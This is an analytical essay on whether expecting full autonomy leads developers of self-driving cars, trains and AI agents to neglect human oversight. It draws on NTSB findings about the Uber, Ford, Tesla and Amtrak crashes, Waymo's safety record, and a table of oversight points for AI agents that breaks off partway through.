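On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 ran off the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver said the car was in self-driving mode, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026). But NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) reports that the driver had turned on Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was traveling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed.

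The NTSB's findings are preliminary and do not yet include a probable cause. On the facts so far, better attention monitoring might not have prevented the crash, since a driver can watch the road and still press the wrong pedal, or press the right one too hard. A safeguard for this kind of crash would have to act on the accelerator, perhaps by withholding full power when the street is about to end. But that would limit the driver's ability to override the software, which human supervision depends on.

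The Katy crash is a reason not to count every crash on Autopilot or Full Self-Driving as a failure of monitoring. Emirates 24/7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home* reports that since 2016 NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations into Tesla crashes that may have involved driver assistance, and that about two dozen people died in those crashes. Some of the drivers may have been inattentive, while others may have overridden the system or not been using it at all. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* identified further deaths from federal records, but redactions limit what the public can learn from those records.

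### Expectation, cost or doubt

Tesla first monitored drivers by measuring steering torque, as did several carmakers that had made no promises like Musk's, probably because it was cheap and the hardware was already in the car. An expectation of full autonomy isn't needed to explain that choice. It is a more plausible explanation for Tesla's driver monitoring after 2017, when the company was selling Model 3s with an inactive cabin camera and Musk was saying that drivers' vigilance would soon be irrelevant.

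In November 2017, General Motors forecast driverless taxis at commercial scale in 2019, a horizon about as short as Tesla's, yet it put a driver-facing camera in the 2018 Cadillac CT6. So a company can expect autonomy soon and still monitor drivers. But GM expected autonomy in a separate fleet of taxis, and Cadillac owners would still have had to supervise their cars even if the taxis had arrived on time. Tesla expected a software update to make its customers' own cars driverless, and Transport Topics reported in July 2026 that Musk was still preparing to do this. Driver monitoring in a Tesla would become unnecessary once the forecast came true, so Tesla had a reason to delay it that GM did not.

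The camera's later history suggests that expecting autonomy soon was not the only obstacle to investing in monitoring, because Tesla improved its monitoring while Musk's public forecasts stayed short. In September 2023 he still thought the software was very close to being safer than a human without supervision. Three months later Tesla was using camera monitoring and had agreed to strengthen its warnings in a recall, probably because of pressure from NHTSA. The recall shows that a regulator can get a company to improve its safeguards without changing the company's forecast, although the forecast may still have delayed the improvements until then.

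Tesla's internal records from 2015 to 2019 could settle much of this. If engineers tested eye tracking and it failed for many drivers, Musk's account is right, and leaving it out was reasonable at the time. If managers rejected it on price without asking how long drivers would need it, incentives are enough to explain the decision. Showing that expectations of autonomy drove the decision would take more specific evidence, such as a budget or an email in which someone weighed the camera's cost against the few months they thought it would be useful. The closest public evidence is an unnamed source's remark that Musk "was confident we wouldn't need it," which gives no reason for his confidence.

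## Three cases that test the explanation: Uber, Ford and Amtrak

At Tesla, a forecast of autonomy, the cost of sensors and doubts about eye tracking all favored the same decision, so it is hard to tell which one caused it. Crashes involving organizations with different expectations make the causes easier to separate. Uber was testing cars it meant to run without drivers. Ford was selling cars that their owners would have to supervise for years. Amtrak was running trains on a line where automatic speed control was not yet working, and nobody planned to remove the engineer. If expecting full autonomy soon leads developers to neglect human oversight, Uber should have had the weakest safeguards and Ford noticeably better ones.

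### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself on a fixed route with one operator at the wheel. The table shows the last six seconds before the crash, based on data and video that the NTSB examined.

| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
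|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Label switches between "other" and vehicle | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Label changes to bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Label changes to "other," and the software plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Label changes to bicycle, now in the car's path, and the software suppresses braking | Looking down |
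| 1 | Software is still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Alarm sounds, and the software plans a gentle slowdown | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Software hands over control | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Hits the woman at 39 mph | |

Each time the software changed its label for the woman, it discarded its record of where she had been. So it treated someone walking steadily across the road as an object standing still, or as a vehicle moving along the next lane. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

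Uber knew that pedestrians jaywalk. It trained its operators on a closed course with motorized dummies, some of which crossed in the wrong place, and operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers on the road. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The company was relying on its operators to deal with a hazard it expected and its software handled badly.

### Braking that depended on the operator

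Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required very hard or very abrupt braking. It then suppressed braking for one second, without alerting the operator. Uber added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. After that second, the car braked hard only if it could still avoid the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently.

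The software was not designed to brake hard when doing so would only make a crash less severe. If the car had braked at its maximum permitted rate from 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit the woman at less than 20 mph. This estimate does not include the time brakes take to build up force.

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and emergency braking, but Uber had set both to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo told investigators that the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize between commands from both systems. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. The simulated car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less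 than 10 mph in the other three.

The simulated sensors worked perfectly, so the results probably make the Volvo system look a little better than it is. But when Thatcham Research, a British test center, drove the same model toward a dummy with a bicycle, the car either stopped in time or slowed down a lot.

Uber had technical reasons for both decisions and could have made them without believing that full autonomy was near. Together, the decisions left the operator as the last protection.

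### One operator instead of two

When Uber hired the operator in June 2017, its test cars carried two people. One sat at the wheel, and the other noted unusual events on a laptop, called out road signs and helped to navigate, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. In September and October 2017, about five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to the person at the wheel.

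Uber told investigators that it switched to one person per car because a new dashboard tablet made noting events easy enough for one person to do both jobs, and because it could then run more test cars. The NTSB accepted that the tablet simplified the work but concluded that the change gave the driver more to do and removed a layer of protection.

The operator had last used the tablet 19 minutes before the crash, so it did not distract her. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down to where she had put it. On the previous lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road.

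The NTSB estimated that the operator would have had two to four seconds to respond if she had been watching the road. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time. Braking that quickly is demanding but realistic for a trained operator with a foot above the brake.

A second operator might not have seen the woman either, because that person's main job was to take notes on a laptop. But few people would watch television at the wheel for a whole trip with a colleague in the next seat.

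Uber could also have caught the problem on video, because a camera in the cabin filmed the operator. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed her recordings before the crash, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Supervisors rarely checked the video, and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules, and they probably missed others. Uber fired nine of the 18 and retrained the other nine. It had evidence that its operators were not always watching the road, both when it removed the second person and afterwards.

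The unit had a team for the technical safety of its system, but no formal safety plan and no manager dedicated to the safety of its road tests. Its head of operations also managed road-test safety, despite having no experience in safety management.

### A target for driverless service

Press reports describe pressure that Uber did not mention in its explanation to investigators. Within a week of the crash, The New York Times reported that Uber's self-driving unit was under pressure to offer a driverless service by the end of 2018. The newspaper also reported that the unit's cars were struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between interventions by the operator.

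Managers may set a target that they privately doubt. If they believed this one, then when they removed the second person, they expected the operator's job to last little more than another year. That would support premise 1, that the developer expected full autonomy soon.

It would not establish premise 2, that the expectation reduced investment in safeguards. Expecting full autonomy soon is a poor reason to do without a second operator or more video review by supervisors, because both cost little upfront. Uber's stated wish to run more cars explains the staffing change better. It may have wanted more cars to meet the reported deadline, to catch up with competitors such as Waymo, or to collect data at a lower cost per mile.

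The car needed help about every 13 miles, so managers had little reason to think that its software already made few dangerous errors. They might still have thought so, which would have made a second person seem unnecessary.

The reported target was far too early. Uber had not launched a driverless service when it agreed in December 2020 to sell the unit to a competitor, Aurora.

### What Uber restored

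Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state. When it resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh offices, it had changed much of its approach.

| | Before the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two, with the second also watching the road |
| Attention checks | Cabin video that supervisors rarely reviewed | A camera that alerts the operator and a supervisor |
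| Volvo's emergency braking | Off when Uber's software was driving | Always on |
| Hard braking in an emergency | After a one-second delay, and only if it could prevent a crash | Without the delay, and also to make a crash less severe |
| Limit on driving time | 10 hours | 4 hours per shift, with a break after 2 |
| Top speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |
| Responsibility for operational safety | Head of operations | A separate safety department |

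Uber could have done most of this before the crash. It had run its cars with two operators until the previous fall. It solved the radar problem by changing the frequency of its own radars, and worked with Volvo to settle which system's braking commands took priority. Its internal review also recommended adding an independent system that brakes when a collision is imminent, a kind of system the Volvo had when it left the factory.

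The braking delay is a less certain case. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing it, but was then testing at no more than 25 mph. The delay might have been harder to remove at 45 mph, because at that speed the car has to judge hazards from farther away.

These changes are weak evidence of why the safeguards were missing. Uber restored them after a death, two safety reviews and the loss of its permission to test in Arizona, any of which could have changed its priorities without changing when it expected full autonomy.

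The expectation of full autonomy soon better explains one of the gaps, Uber's lack of a safety management system. Such a system is a company-wide method for finding and controlling risks, and is common in aviation. Uber began to introduce one after the crash, and told investigators in May 2019 that this would take four or five years. A company that hoped to have driverless cars in service within about a year had little reason to start such a long project for the sake of its test operators, although much of the system would have stayed useful after they had gone.

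### Ford's BlueCruise in San Antonio and Philadelphia

In February and March 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es drove into stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, and three people in those vehicles died. Both Fords were using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system, in a mode that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved highways. In each case a vehicle ahead had just swerved around the stationary one, as in Tesla's Culver City crash, and neither the Ford nor its driver braked.

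The driver in San Antonio was following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the car's central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The NTSB found that even the shortest of these glances at the road restarted BlueCruise's five-second timer. The system therefore rated him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, for the last 550 feet.

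A stricter timer might not have prevented the crash. BlueCruise alerted the driver 29 and 8 seconds before impact, and he looked away again both times. Euro NCAP's rules, which also add up shorter glances away, might have triggered another alert, but nobody can tell whether it would have come in time because the camera system saved only the last five seconds. A temporary lockout after repeated alerts might have worked better than another alert.

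In Philadelphia, the system recorded the driver as looking through the windshield throughout the last five seconds. But a picture from the cabin camera shows her holding a rectangular object, probably her phone, at about the height of the top of the steering wheel. In the investigators' test, the system classified looking at a phone in that position as looking at the road.

She was also impaired by alcohol and driving at about 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit, so better monitoring would have dealt with only part of the danger. Ford had a feature that adjusts the car's cruising speed to the posted limit, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it or set it to allow 20 mph over the limit. The NTSB cited the poor integration of the two features as a contributing cause of the crash.

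Ford designed its cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car was traveling above 65 mph. It worried that the sensors would mistake signs or overpasses for stopped cars and make the car brake suddenly in traffic. The owner's manual did not mention this limit. Uber had suppressed braking for much the same reason, and both companies relied on an attentive person to compensate.

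### What Ford expected of autonomy

Ford was also optimistic about full autonomy for a time. The year after it promised cars without steering wheels, it announced a $1 billion investment in Argo AI to develop the software. When Ford gave up on Argo in October 2022, Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were a long way off.

But Ford had planned those cars for a ride-hailing service. Even if Argo had succeeded, the owner of a 2022 Mach-E would still have had to watch the road, so Ford had no obvious reason to regard BlueCruise's driver monitoring as temporary. Even Ford's more recent plans are slower than Tesla's forecasts. Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026) links to a report that Ford will offer its first eyes-off system in 2028. Under that plan, drivers would have to keep supervising until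 at least six years after the 2022 model year, though the plan doesn't show what Ford expected when it designed the 2022 car.

The weaknesses in Ford's monitoring therefore count against a strong form of the expectation explanation, in which companies neglect monitoring only because they expect to do without it soon. Equipment costs don't easily explain the weaknesses either. The car already had a camera that tracked the driver's eyes, and requiring longer glances would mainly have meant changing the software. Such an inexpensive change is worth making even for a short interim, so how soon Ford expected full autonomy should hardly have affected the decision.

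Ford may have wanted to spare its subscribers more alerts, or it may not have examined the timer closely. Studies from 2019 had found that patterns of repeated glances indicate distraction better than the length of any one glance. The NTSB attributes design gaps like Ford's to the lack of federal guidance for Level 2 systems, but the European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024.

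A weaker form of the expectation explanation, that expecting full autonomy soon makes neglect worse, could still be true. Ford's safeguards went further than those in the Teslas involved in the earlier crashes. Ford monitored drivers' eyes and limited hands-free driving to approved highways with detailed maps. The NTSB praised both measures, which it had recommended to other carmakers in 2017. This fits the idea that developers build better safeguards when they expect full autonomy to take longer. But Ford did not yet make Level 2 cars in 2017, so it could design BlueCruise using better technology and the findings from Tesla's crashes.

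Ford's change of mind in 2022 also provides a small test. If optimism about autonomy had been holding back its driver monitoring, we might expect the monitoring to improve after Ford closed Argo. Sixteen months later, both crash cars were still running BlueCruise 1.0, the version installed at the factory, which the NTSB says was the most recent software at the time. This is only weak evidence against the expectation explanation, because carmakers often save such changes for new models and Argo had little to do with BlueCruise.

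### Learning about crashes

Ford was also slow to find out about the crashes. It learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when its staff read the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when investigators contacted it. Its cars sent back data on BlueCruise's performance, but not on whether an airbag had gone off. A company that misses crashes will underestimate how much harm its system does and therefore how much any safeguard would help.

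Tesla did much better in this respect, even though it expected full autonomy sooner. It reported 2,439 crashes involving Level 2 systems to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85% of the total. Tesla's cars report crashes automatically far more often than other carmakers' cars do, so the NTSB thinks the other companies are probably missing many of theirs. Tesla also uses data from its cars to develop self-driving software, so its ambition to reach full autonomy may have strengthened this safeguard even if it weakened others.

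### A train without automatic speed control

In the Amtrak case, a person was in full control of the vehicle. On December 18, 2017, the first day of regular passenger service on the route, Amtrak train 501 entered a 30 mph curve near DuPont, Washington, at 78 mph. It derailed, and some of its cars fell onto a highway. Three passengers died.

Positive train control slows a train automatically if the engineer fails to. The railroad planned to use it on this line, but it was not yet working. The system is a safeguard rather than a form of autonomy, because the engineer would still have driven the train, as a driver still drives a car with emergency braking. The case is relevant because people had to manage without something they expected to have soon.

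In its 2019 report on the derailment, the NTSB mainly blamed Sound Transit, the regional agency that owned the track, for failing to reduce the curve's danger effectively while train control was missing. The engineer had missed a sign two miles before the curve that warned of the lower speed limit. The board also found that he had too little training on the route and the new locomotive.

Cheap temporary measures were available. In 2015, after another Amtrak train derailed on a curve in Philadelphia, Congress told passenger railroads to identify places where the speed limit falls by more than 20 mph. It suggested extra signs, larger crews and more communication between crew members. The limit at DuPont fell by 49 mph. An extra sign costs so little that it would have been worth installing even if train control had been only weeks away.

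Officials may have seen temporary solutions as less urgent because they expected the permanent one soon. But the board's finding shows only that an effective mitigation was missing, not that this was the reason. Officials may have believed the existing sign and the engineer's training were enough.

Congress required train control nationally by the end of 2015, then extended the deadline to the end of 2018. The delay helps to explain why the curve had no automatic protection, but the harm did not require a mistaken forecast. The agencies opened the line knowing that train control was not working, and the train crashed on the first day.

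### The cases against the four premises

Uber comes closest to meeting all four premises, but no one has yet proved that its expectations explain its missing safeguards. At Ford, that explanation is implausible for the cars that crashed. In the entries for Amtrak, the arrival of automatic speed control counts as the equivalent of full autonomy.

| Premise | Uber, Tempe | Ford, San Antonio and Philadelphia | Amtrak, DuPont |
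|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Expected it soon | Probably, if managers believed the reported 2018 target | For a taxi fleet, but not for customers' cars | Yes |
| 2. Expectation reduced safeguards | Possible, but Uber cited the tablet and a wish for more cars | Unlikely, since the missing changes were mostly to software | Possible, but the motive is unknown |
| 3. Interim outlasted the forecast | Yes | No known forecast for these cars | Nationally yes, but the crash came on the first day |
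| 4. Safeguards would have prevented the harm | Probably | Uncertain, given the ignored alerts in one crash and the alcohol and speeding in the other | Probably |

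## Whether to skip the stage in which people and machines share control

A developer that expects full autonomy can wait to release its car until the car no longer needs human supervision. This is the main objection to the claim that expecting full autonomy leads developers to neglect human oversight, and the best example is Google, whose self-driving project became Waymo.

### Google's commuter test

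In fall 2012, Google lent self-driving Lexus cars to employees from outside the project for the freeway part of their commutes. Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) says that the volunteers merged onto the freeway by hand, settled into one lane and then switched on the self-driving feature. Google told them that the technology was at an early stage and that they had to pay attention all the time. They signed forms promising to do so and knew that a camera was filming them.

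The volunteers liked the cars. One woman found she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work. But they paid less attention than they had promised. While his car was traveling at 65 mph, one man turned around to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone.

John Krafcik, who took over the project in 2015, later described worse lapses. Dave (2017), in *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*, reported that videos of the tests showed people napping, putting on makeup and fiddling with their phones. Krafcik said that a couple of days after the napping incident, Google decided to work only on cars that need no human intervention. Dave dates the filmed tests to 2013 and gives a top speed of 56 mph, so the two accounts may describe different trips. Google also made the decision because a fully autonomous car could carry people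 who cannot drive.

Both accounts give examples of lapses but not how common they were, and neither mentions an alert for drivers who looked away. The test is therefore good evidence that a signed promise and a recording camera do not keep people attentive, but weak evidence about whether a camera that alerts them immediately would.

In a 2016 interview quoted in *Google Self-Driving Car Exec Talks Fatal Tesla Crash* (Crowe, 2016), Krafcik argued more broadly that risk increases as Level 2 systems get better but not good enough for people to stop watching. This is true only if drivers' lapses increase faster than the system's errors decrease. In the earlier example, where an update halved the errors, harm would have risen by half if the supervisor had then missed three times as large a share of them. Krafcik may be right about some systems, but the commuter test measured neither rate.

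### What Google gave up and what it kept

Google had seen highway driving with a human supervisor as a quick way to get a product on the market. It probably found this plan easier to give up because it was then forecasting that the public would have self-driving cars within five years. A company that expected to need human drivers for another 30 years would have had more reason to sell the partial product and work on keeping people attentive. In this case, expecting full autonomy soon may have protected customers.

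Skipping the stage of shared control spared Google's customers from supervising the cars, but it did not end the need for supervision. Google employees trained as safety drivers spent years supervising its test cars, and the public could not take driverless rides until 2020.

Uber also declined to sell a partially automated product, yet it removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely checked the cabin video. Going straight for Level 4 makes a developer safer only if it supports its test operators properly. The objection therefore leaves a narrower claim standing, that expecting full autonomy soon is most dangerous at a company that still relies on human supervisors, whether they are customers or staff.

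### The case for each level

General Motors (GM), for example, sells Level 2 automation with close monitoring. Its Super Cruise system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but tracks their eyes to check that they are watching the road, according to Axios' *GM plans "eyes-off" self-driving car system in AI advancement* (2025). In October 2025, GM said drivers had traveled more than 700 million hands-free miles with no reported crashes attributed to the system. The best arguments for this approach are that it is available now, on about 600,000 miles of North American road, and that an attentive person can deal with situations no engineer foresaw.

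GM's crash figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a crash in which the system missed a hazard may count as the driver's fault, and because carmakers are unaware of many crashes, as Ford was.

The argument for Level 3 is that people don't have to monitor the system while it drives, a task they do badly. They may read or watch a film, and the manufacturer is liable for the driving, which gives it a reason to restrict the system to conditions it can handle. But someone absorbed in a film may know nothing about the traffic when the car signals them to take over.

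At Level 4, the car has to cope with its own failures, so nobody aboard needs to regain awareness quickly. Krafcik thought going straight to Level 4 was much harder but right. The main drawback is that people outside areas with driverless taxis get no benefit until the technology reaches them. On its safety data page, Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study which found that deploying automated cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting for much better ones. Companies that sell Level 2 systems could make the same argument only if those systems made driving safer, and IIHS found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

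### How a handover works

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for Level 3 cars that keep their lane on highways. It originally limited them to 37 mph (60 km/h) but now allows up to 81 mph (130 km/h). Under these rules, control passes from the car to the person in three steps.

1. **Request.** The car is approaching its exit, or it meets something such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. It asks the person to take over, and any built-in screen they were using for something else switches off.
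2. **Regained awareness.** The person looks up and works out where the other vehicles are, how fast they are moving and why the car needs help. The car keeps driving in the meantime, and runs the wipers and lights if the person will need them.
3. **Control.** The person steers and brakes, and the system stops driving.

The research on handovers measures takeover time up to the first steering or braking, but drivers can grab the wheel before they understand what is happening. Krafcik told reporters that Google's volunteers found it hard to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness." In its 2015 account, Waymo cited a Virginia Tech study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and a government study in which some took up to 17 seconds to respond and take over.

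Speed makes this much harder. If a driver needs eight seconds to take over, the car travels about 440 feet in that time at 37 mph, but about 950 feet at 81 mph. To give the same warning at 81 mph, the car has to recognize the problem from more than twice as far away. Switching off the built-in screens helps bring the driver's attention back, but doesn't affect a phone in the driver's hand.

If the person does not respond, or if the car has a severe failure, the UN rules require the car to carry out a "minimum risk manoeuvre" by stopping on the shoulder, in the slowest lane or, if necessary, in its own lane. If a collision is imminent, the car itself must try to avoid it or make it less serious.

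These rules go further than SAE International's definition of Level 3, which does not guarantee that the car can reach safety by itself. If the driver has fallen asleep, the car should come to a stop rather than crash. However, a car stopped in a highway lane endangers everyone behind it, as the Ford crashes showed.

### Why Mercedes and BMW withdrew Level 3

BMW and Mercedes both left Level 3 out of new versions of their flagship cars in early 2026. The German technology site heise reported in *Autonomous Driving* that BMW was dropping it from the 7 Series that April, after Mercedes had removed it from the revised S-Class. Both companies switched to hands-free or more capable Level 2 systems. The table compares the two withdrawn systems with the Level 2 system that BMW introduced in its iX3.

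| | BMW Personal Pilot L3 | Mercedes Drive Pilot | BMW Motorway Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation level | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Top speed | 37 mph | 59 mph in Germany, 40 mph in the US | 81 mph |
| Price | €6,000 | Hardware plus $2,500 a year in the US | €1,450, including city features |
| The driver may | Look away | Look away | Let go of the wheel but not look away |

BMW cited limited benefit to customers and a lack of demand when it abandoned Level 3 automated driving. The system also needed expensive lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and did not work at normal highway speeds, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving*. BMW's head of research and development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand was not high enough to make Level 3 profitable, according to S&P Global, a market research company. He left open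 a return to Level 3 if it could become profitable.

Mercedes had similar reasons for pausing Drive Pilot. In the US, the system worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight. Jacobs, in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, also points to a supply problem, because Mercedes had ended its contract with its lidar supplier. A spokesperson said the company did not want to offer a system with little benefit to customers, and that a much better one would come within two or three years.

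None of the companies cited dangerous handovers as a reason, so the withdrawals are poor evidence that Level 3 is unsafe. They are not evidence that it is safe either, because few people used it. The companies' reasons are still partly connected to safety, because the low speeds that made the systems unattractive also made handovers easier, and a more useful product would have required a harder handover.

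The withdrawals bring back human supervision in one setting. Drivers of an older 7 Series with the Level 3 option could read emails in a slow traffic jam on a German highway, while drivers of a new one have to watch the road. Few buyers chose that option, so the direct effect is small. The spread of Level 2 matters more, because it has drivers supervise their cars at higher speeds and on city streets. S&P Global expects sales of advanced Level 2 systems to grow much faster than sales of Level 3 until 2030. Much of that supervised driving would otherwise have been done by hand, so these systems create new periods of shared control as well as prolonging old ones.

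Mercedes can't reasonably use its forecast of a better system in two years to justify weak monitoring now, because the hypothetical safeguard would pay for itself in 12 months. A separate United Nations regulation for advanced Level 2 systems keeps the driver responsible throughout, and S&P Global says the regulation requires constant driver monitoring.

### New plans for cars that let people look away

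No passenger car in production had an eyes-off system in October 2026, according to St. John and Householder's *From ‘hands-free’ to ‘eyes-off’* (2026), but several carmakers are still aiming for 2028. S&P Global reports that Ford plans to offer an optional Level 3 system for certain highways by then. Volkswagen hopes to deliver Level 3 in China earlier, in the second half of 2027 (China Daily, *VW targets rollout of L3 capabilities in China in 2027*, 2026).

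The Chinese carmaker BYD announced on December 2, 2026 that it had a license to test Level 3 at up to 75 mph, the speed limit on Chinese highways. Matta notes in *BYD gegen Mercedes* that the license covers only BYD's own test cars. A BYD manager has suggested that customers might get the system from about 2028.

GM plans to introduce eyes-off driving in 2028 on the Cadillac Escalade IQ, an expensive electric SUV. On October 21, 2026, it said it would extend the system to its best-selling pickups and large SUVs, but gave no date. Claims Journal's *GM Targets 'Eyes-Off' Autonomous Driving for Pickups, SUVs* (2026) reports that some industry executives think passing control back and forth between driver and car raises difficult questions about safety and liability.

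GM's chief product officer, Sterling Anderson, says that the company is not developing Level 3. According to Walford's *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (2026), Anderson argues that the SAE levels look like a continuous scale but hide a gap between systems that need a person to be ready and systems that do not. GM intends to go directly from the first kind to the second. Anderson used to run Tesla's Autopilot program, so he knows Level 2 systems well.

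GM skips Level 3 only if its car can always reach a safe stop by itself when the driver ignores a request to take over. Such a car is Level 4 on the highway, and the driver takes over at the exit only because the trip continues. GM's test cars have backup steering, braking and electrical power, which fits this aim. Whatever GM calls the car, it is Level 3 if it needs the driver's help in some emergencies.

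GM is preparing for handovers. In a simulator near Detroit, it has volunteers play the phone game Candy Crush because it absorbs them, then interrupts them with a request to drive. Researchers track their eyes and heart rate and measure how many seconds they need to take full control. They also don't want people to take over when the car can drive safely by itself. Good handovers would be useful even in a Level 4 car, which can pull over without help, because few customers want to stop on the shoulder whenever the car can't continue by itself.

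GM still needs people to supervise its eyes-off driving system. EVMagz reports that the company planned to test it in about 200 cars, each with a human safety driver. Harber's *Building trust in eyes-off driving at GM* (2026) describes a plan to validate the system in one kind of driving before extending it to the next, and in it a GM product manager says that true autonomy "isn't here yet."

### Remote staff and the San Francisco power cut

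Driverless taxis also depend on people, who work remotely. A Waymo car in an unusual situation can request information from one of these workers. On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars sent confirmation requests at once that a backlog built up, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, had its cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

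A hypothetical example shows how quickly requests for help can exceed what the staff can handle. Suppose a city has 1,000 driverless cars, each car asks for help once every two hours, and a worker needs 30 seconds to answer. About four workers can handle the load. If a power cut makes every car ask every five minutes, the company needs 100 workers, so a company staffed for an ordinary day would have far too few.

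Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the stoppage an "operational management failure." According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the company handles each car's request separately.

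Waymo has removed the supervisor from these cars, but they still rely on people. This kind of help is compatible with full autonomy because the remote workers answer questions rather than monitor the road for errors. The company says an independent audit found that its remote assistance program follows the industry's best practices. It also says that remote assistance is part of the reason it could expand safely.

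When human help is slow, a robotaxi waits, much as an AI agent waits for a person to approve its next action. Waiting is usually safer than guessing, but a street full of waiting cars can delay a fire engine. In *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (Insurance Journal, 2025), Koopman says regulators should now require companies to prove they can handle an earthquake.

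Nothing in Waymo's account suggests that it neglected remote staffing because it expected to need no remote staff soon. Waymo says it set up the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was young and had not adapted them to the service's current size. Its main technical remedy is to give the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. That should reduce requests, but in the next emergency thousands of cars may need help with a different question.

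### How safe driverless service is

The best evidence for going straight to Level 4 is the crash record of Waymo's taxis. The table shows the crash rates that the earlier percentages are based on, per million driverless miles up to June 2026.

| Crash outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
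| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Waymo counts all its crashes, regardless of fault, using the reports it must file with NHTSA. It estimates crash rates for human drivers from police-reported crashes and total miles driven in the same counties, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most, because crashes are more common in dense parts of a city.

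Police never hear about many minor crashes, so Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to allow for the estimated 32% that go unreported. This adjustment favors Waymo, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about three-quarters.

The result for serious injuries is based on few crashes. Waymo had about three crashes with serious injuries, compared with the 58 predicted from the human rate. Even if that count was low by chance and Waymo's long-run average for the same mileage were nine, the reduction would still be about 84%. However, the count may miss some crashes because Waymo classifies the severity as unknown when it can't get the police report in time. Waymo also hasn't driven enough miles to test separately whether its cars cause fewer deaths.

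Waymo's safety advantage varies between cities mainly because human crash rates do. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.56 in Phoenix, compared with human benchmarks of 6.71 and 1.95, which is 90% fewer in San Francisco and 71% fewer in Phoenix. The advantage also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

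The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it is a fair measure of the driving that driverless taxis replace, but not of what an attentive driver could do with a good Level 2 system. It also excludes freeways, where GM, Ford and BYD want to let people look away from the road.

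## AI agents and the tools for checking them

Most AI agents are not yet fully autonomous, because someone still has to notice and correct their errors. Agents improve much faster than self-driving cars do, so their developers have better grounds to expect full autonomy soon. If that expectation leads developers to neglect human oversight, the neglect should be easy to find in AI agents.

### Where a person can intervene

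Suppose an office worker asks an agent to merge duplicate records in a customer database. With the right tools, the worker has six chances to prevent or repair a mistake.

| Safeguard | What the worker can do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Read that the agent will merge all customers who share an email address, and object that families often share one | The agent may depart from the plan |
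| Restricted permissions | Give the agent access only to a copy of the database | The worker may grant more access than the task needs |
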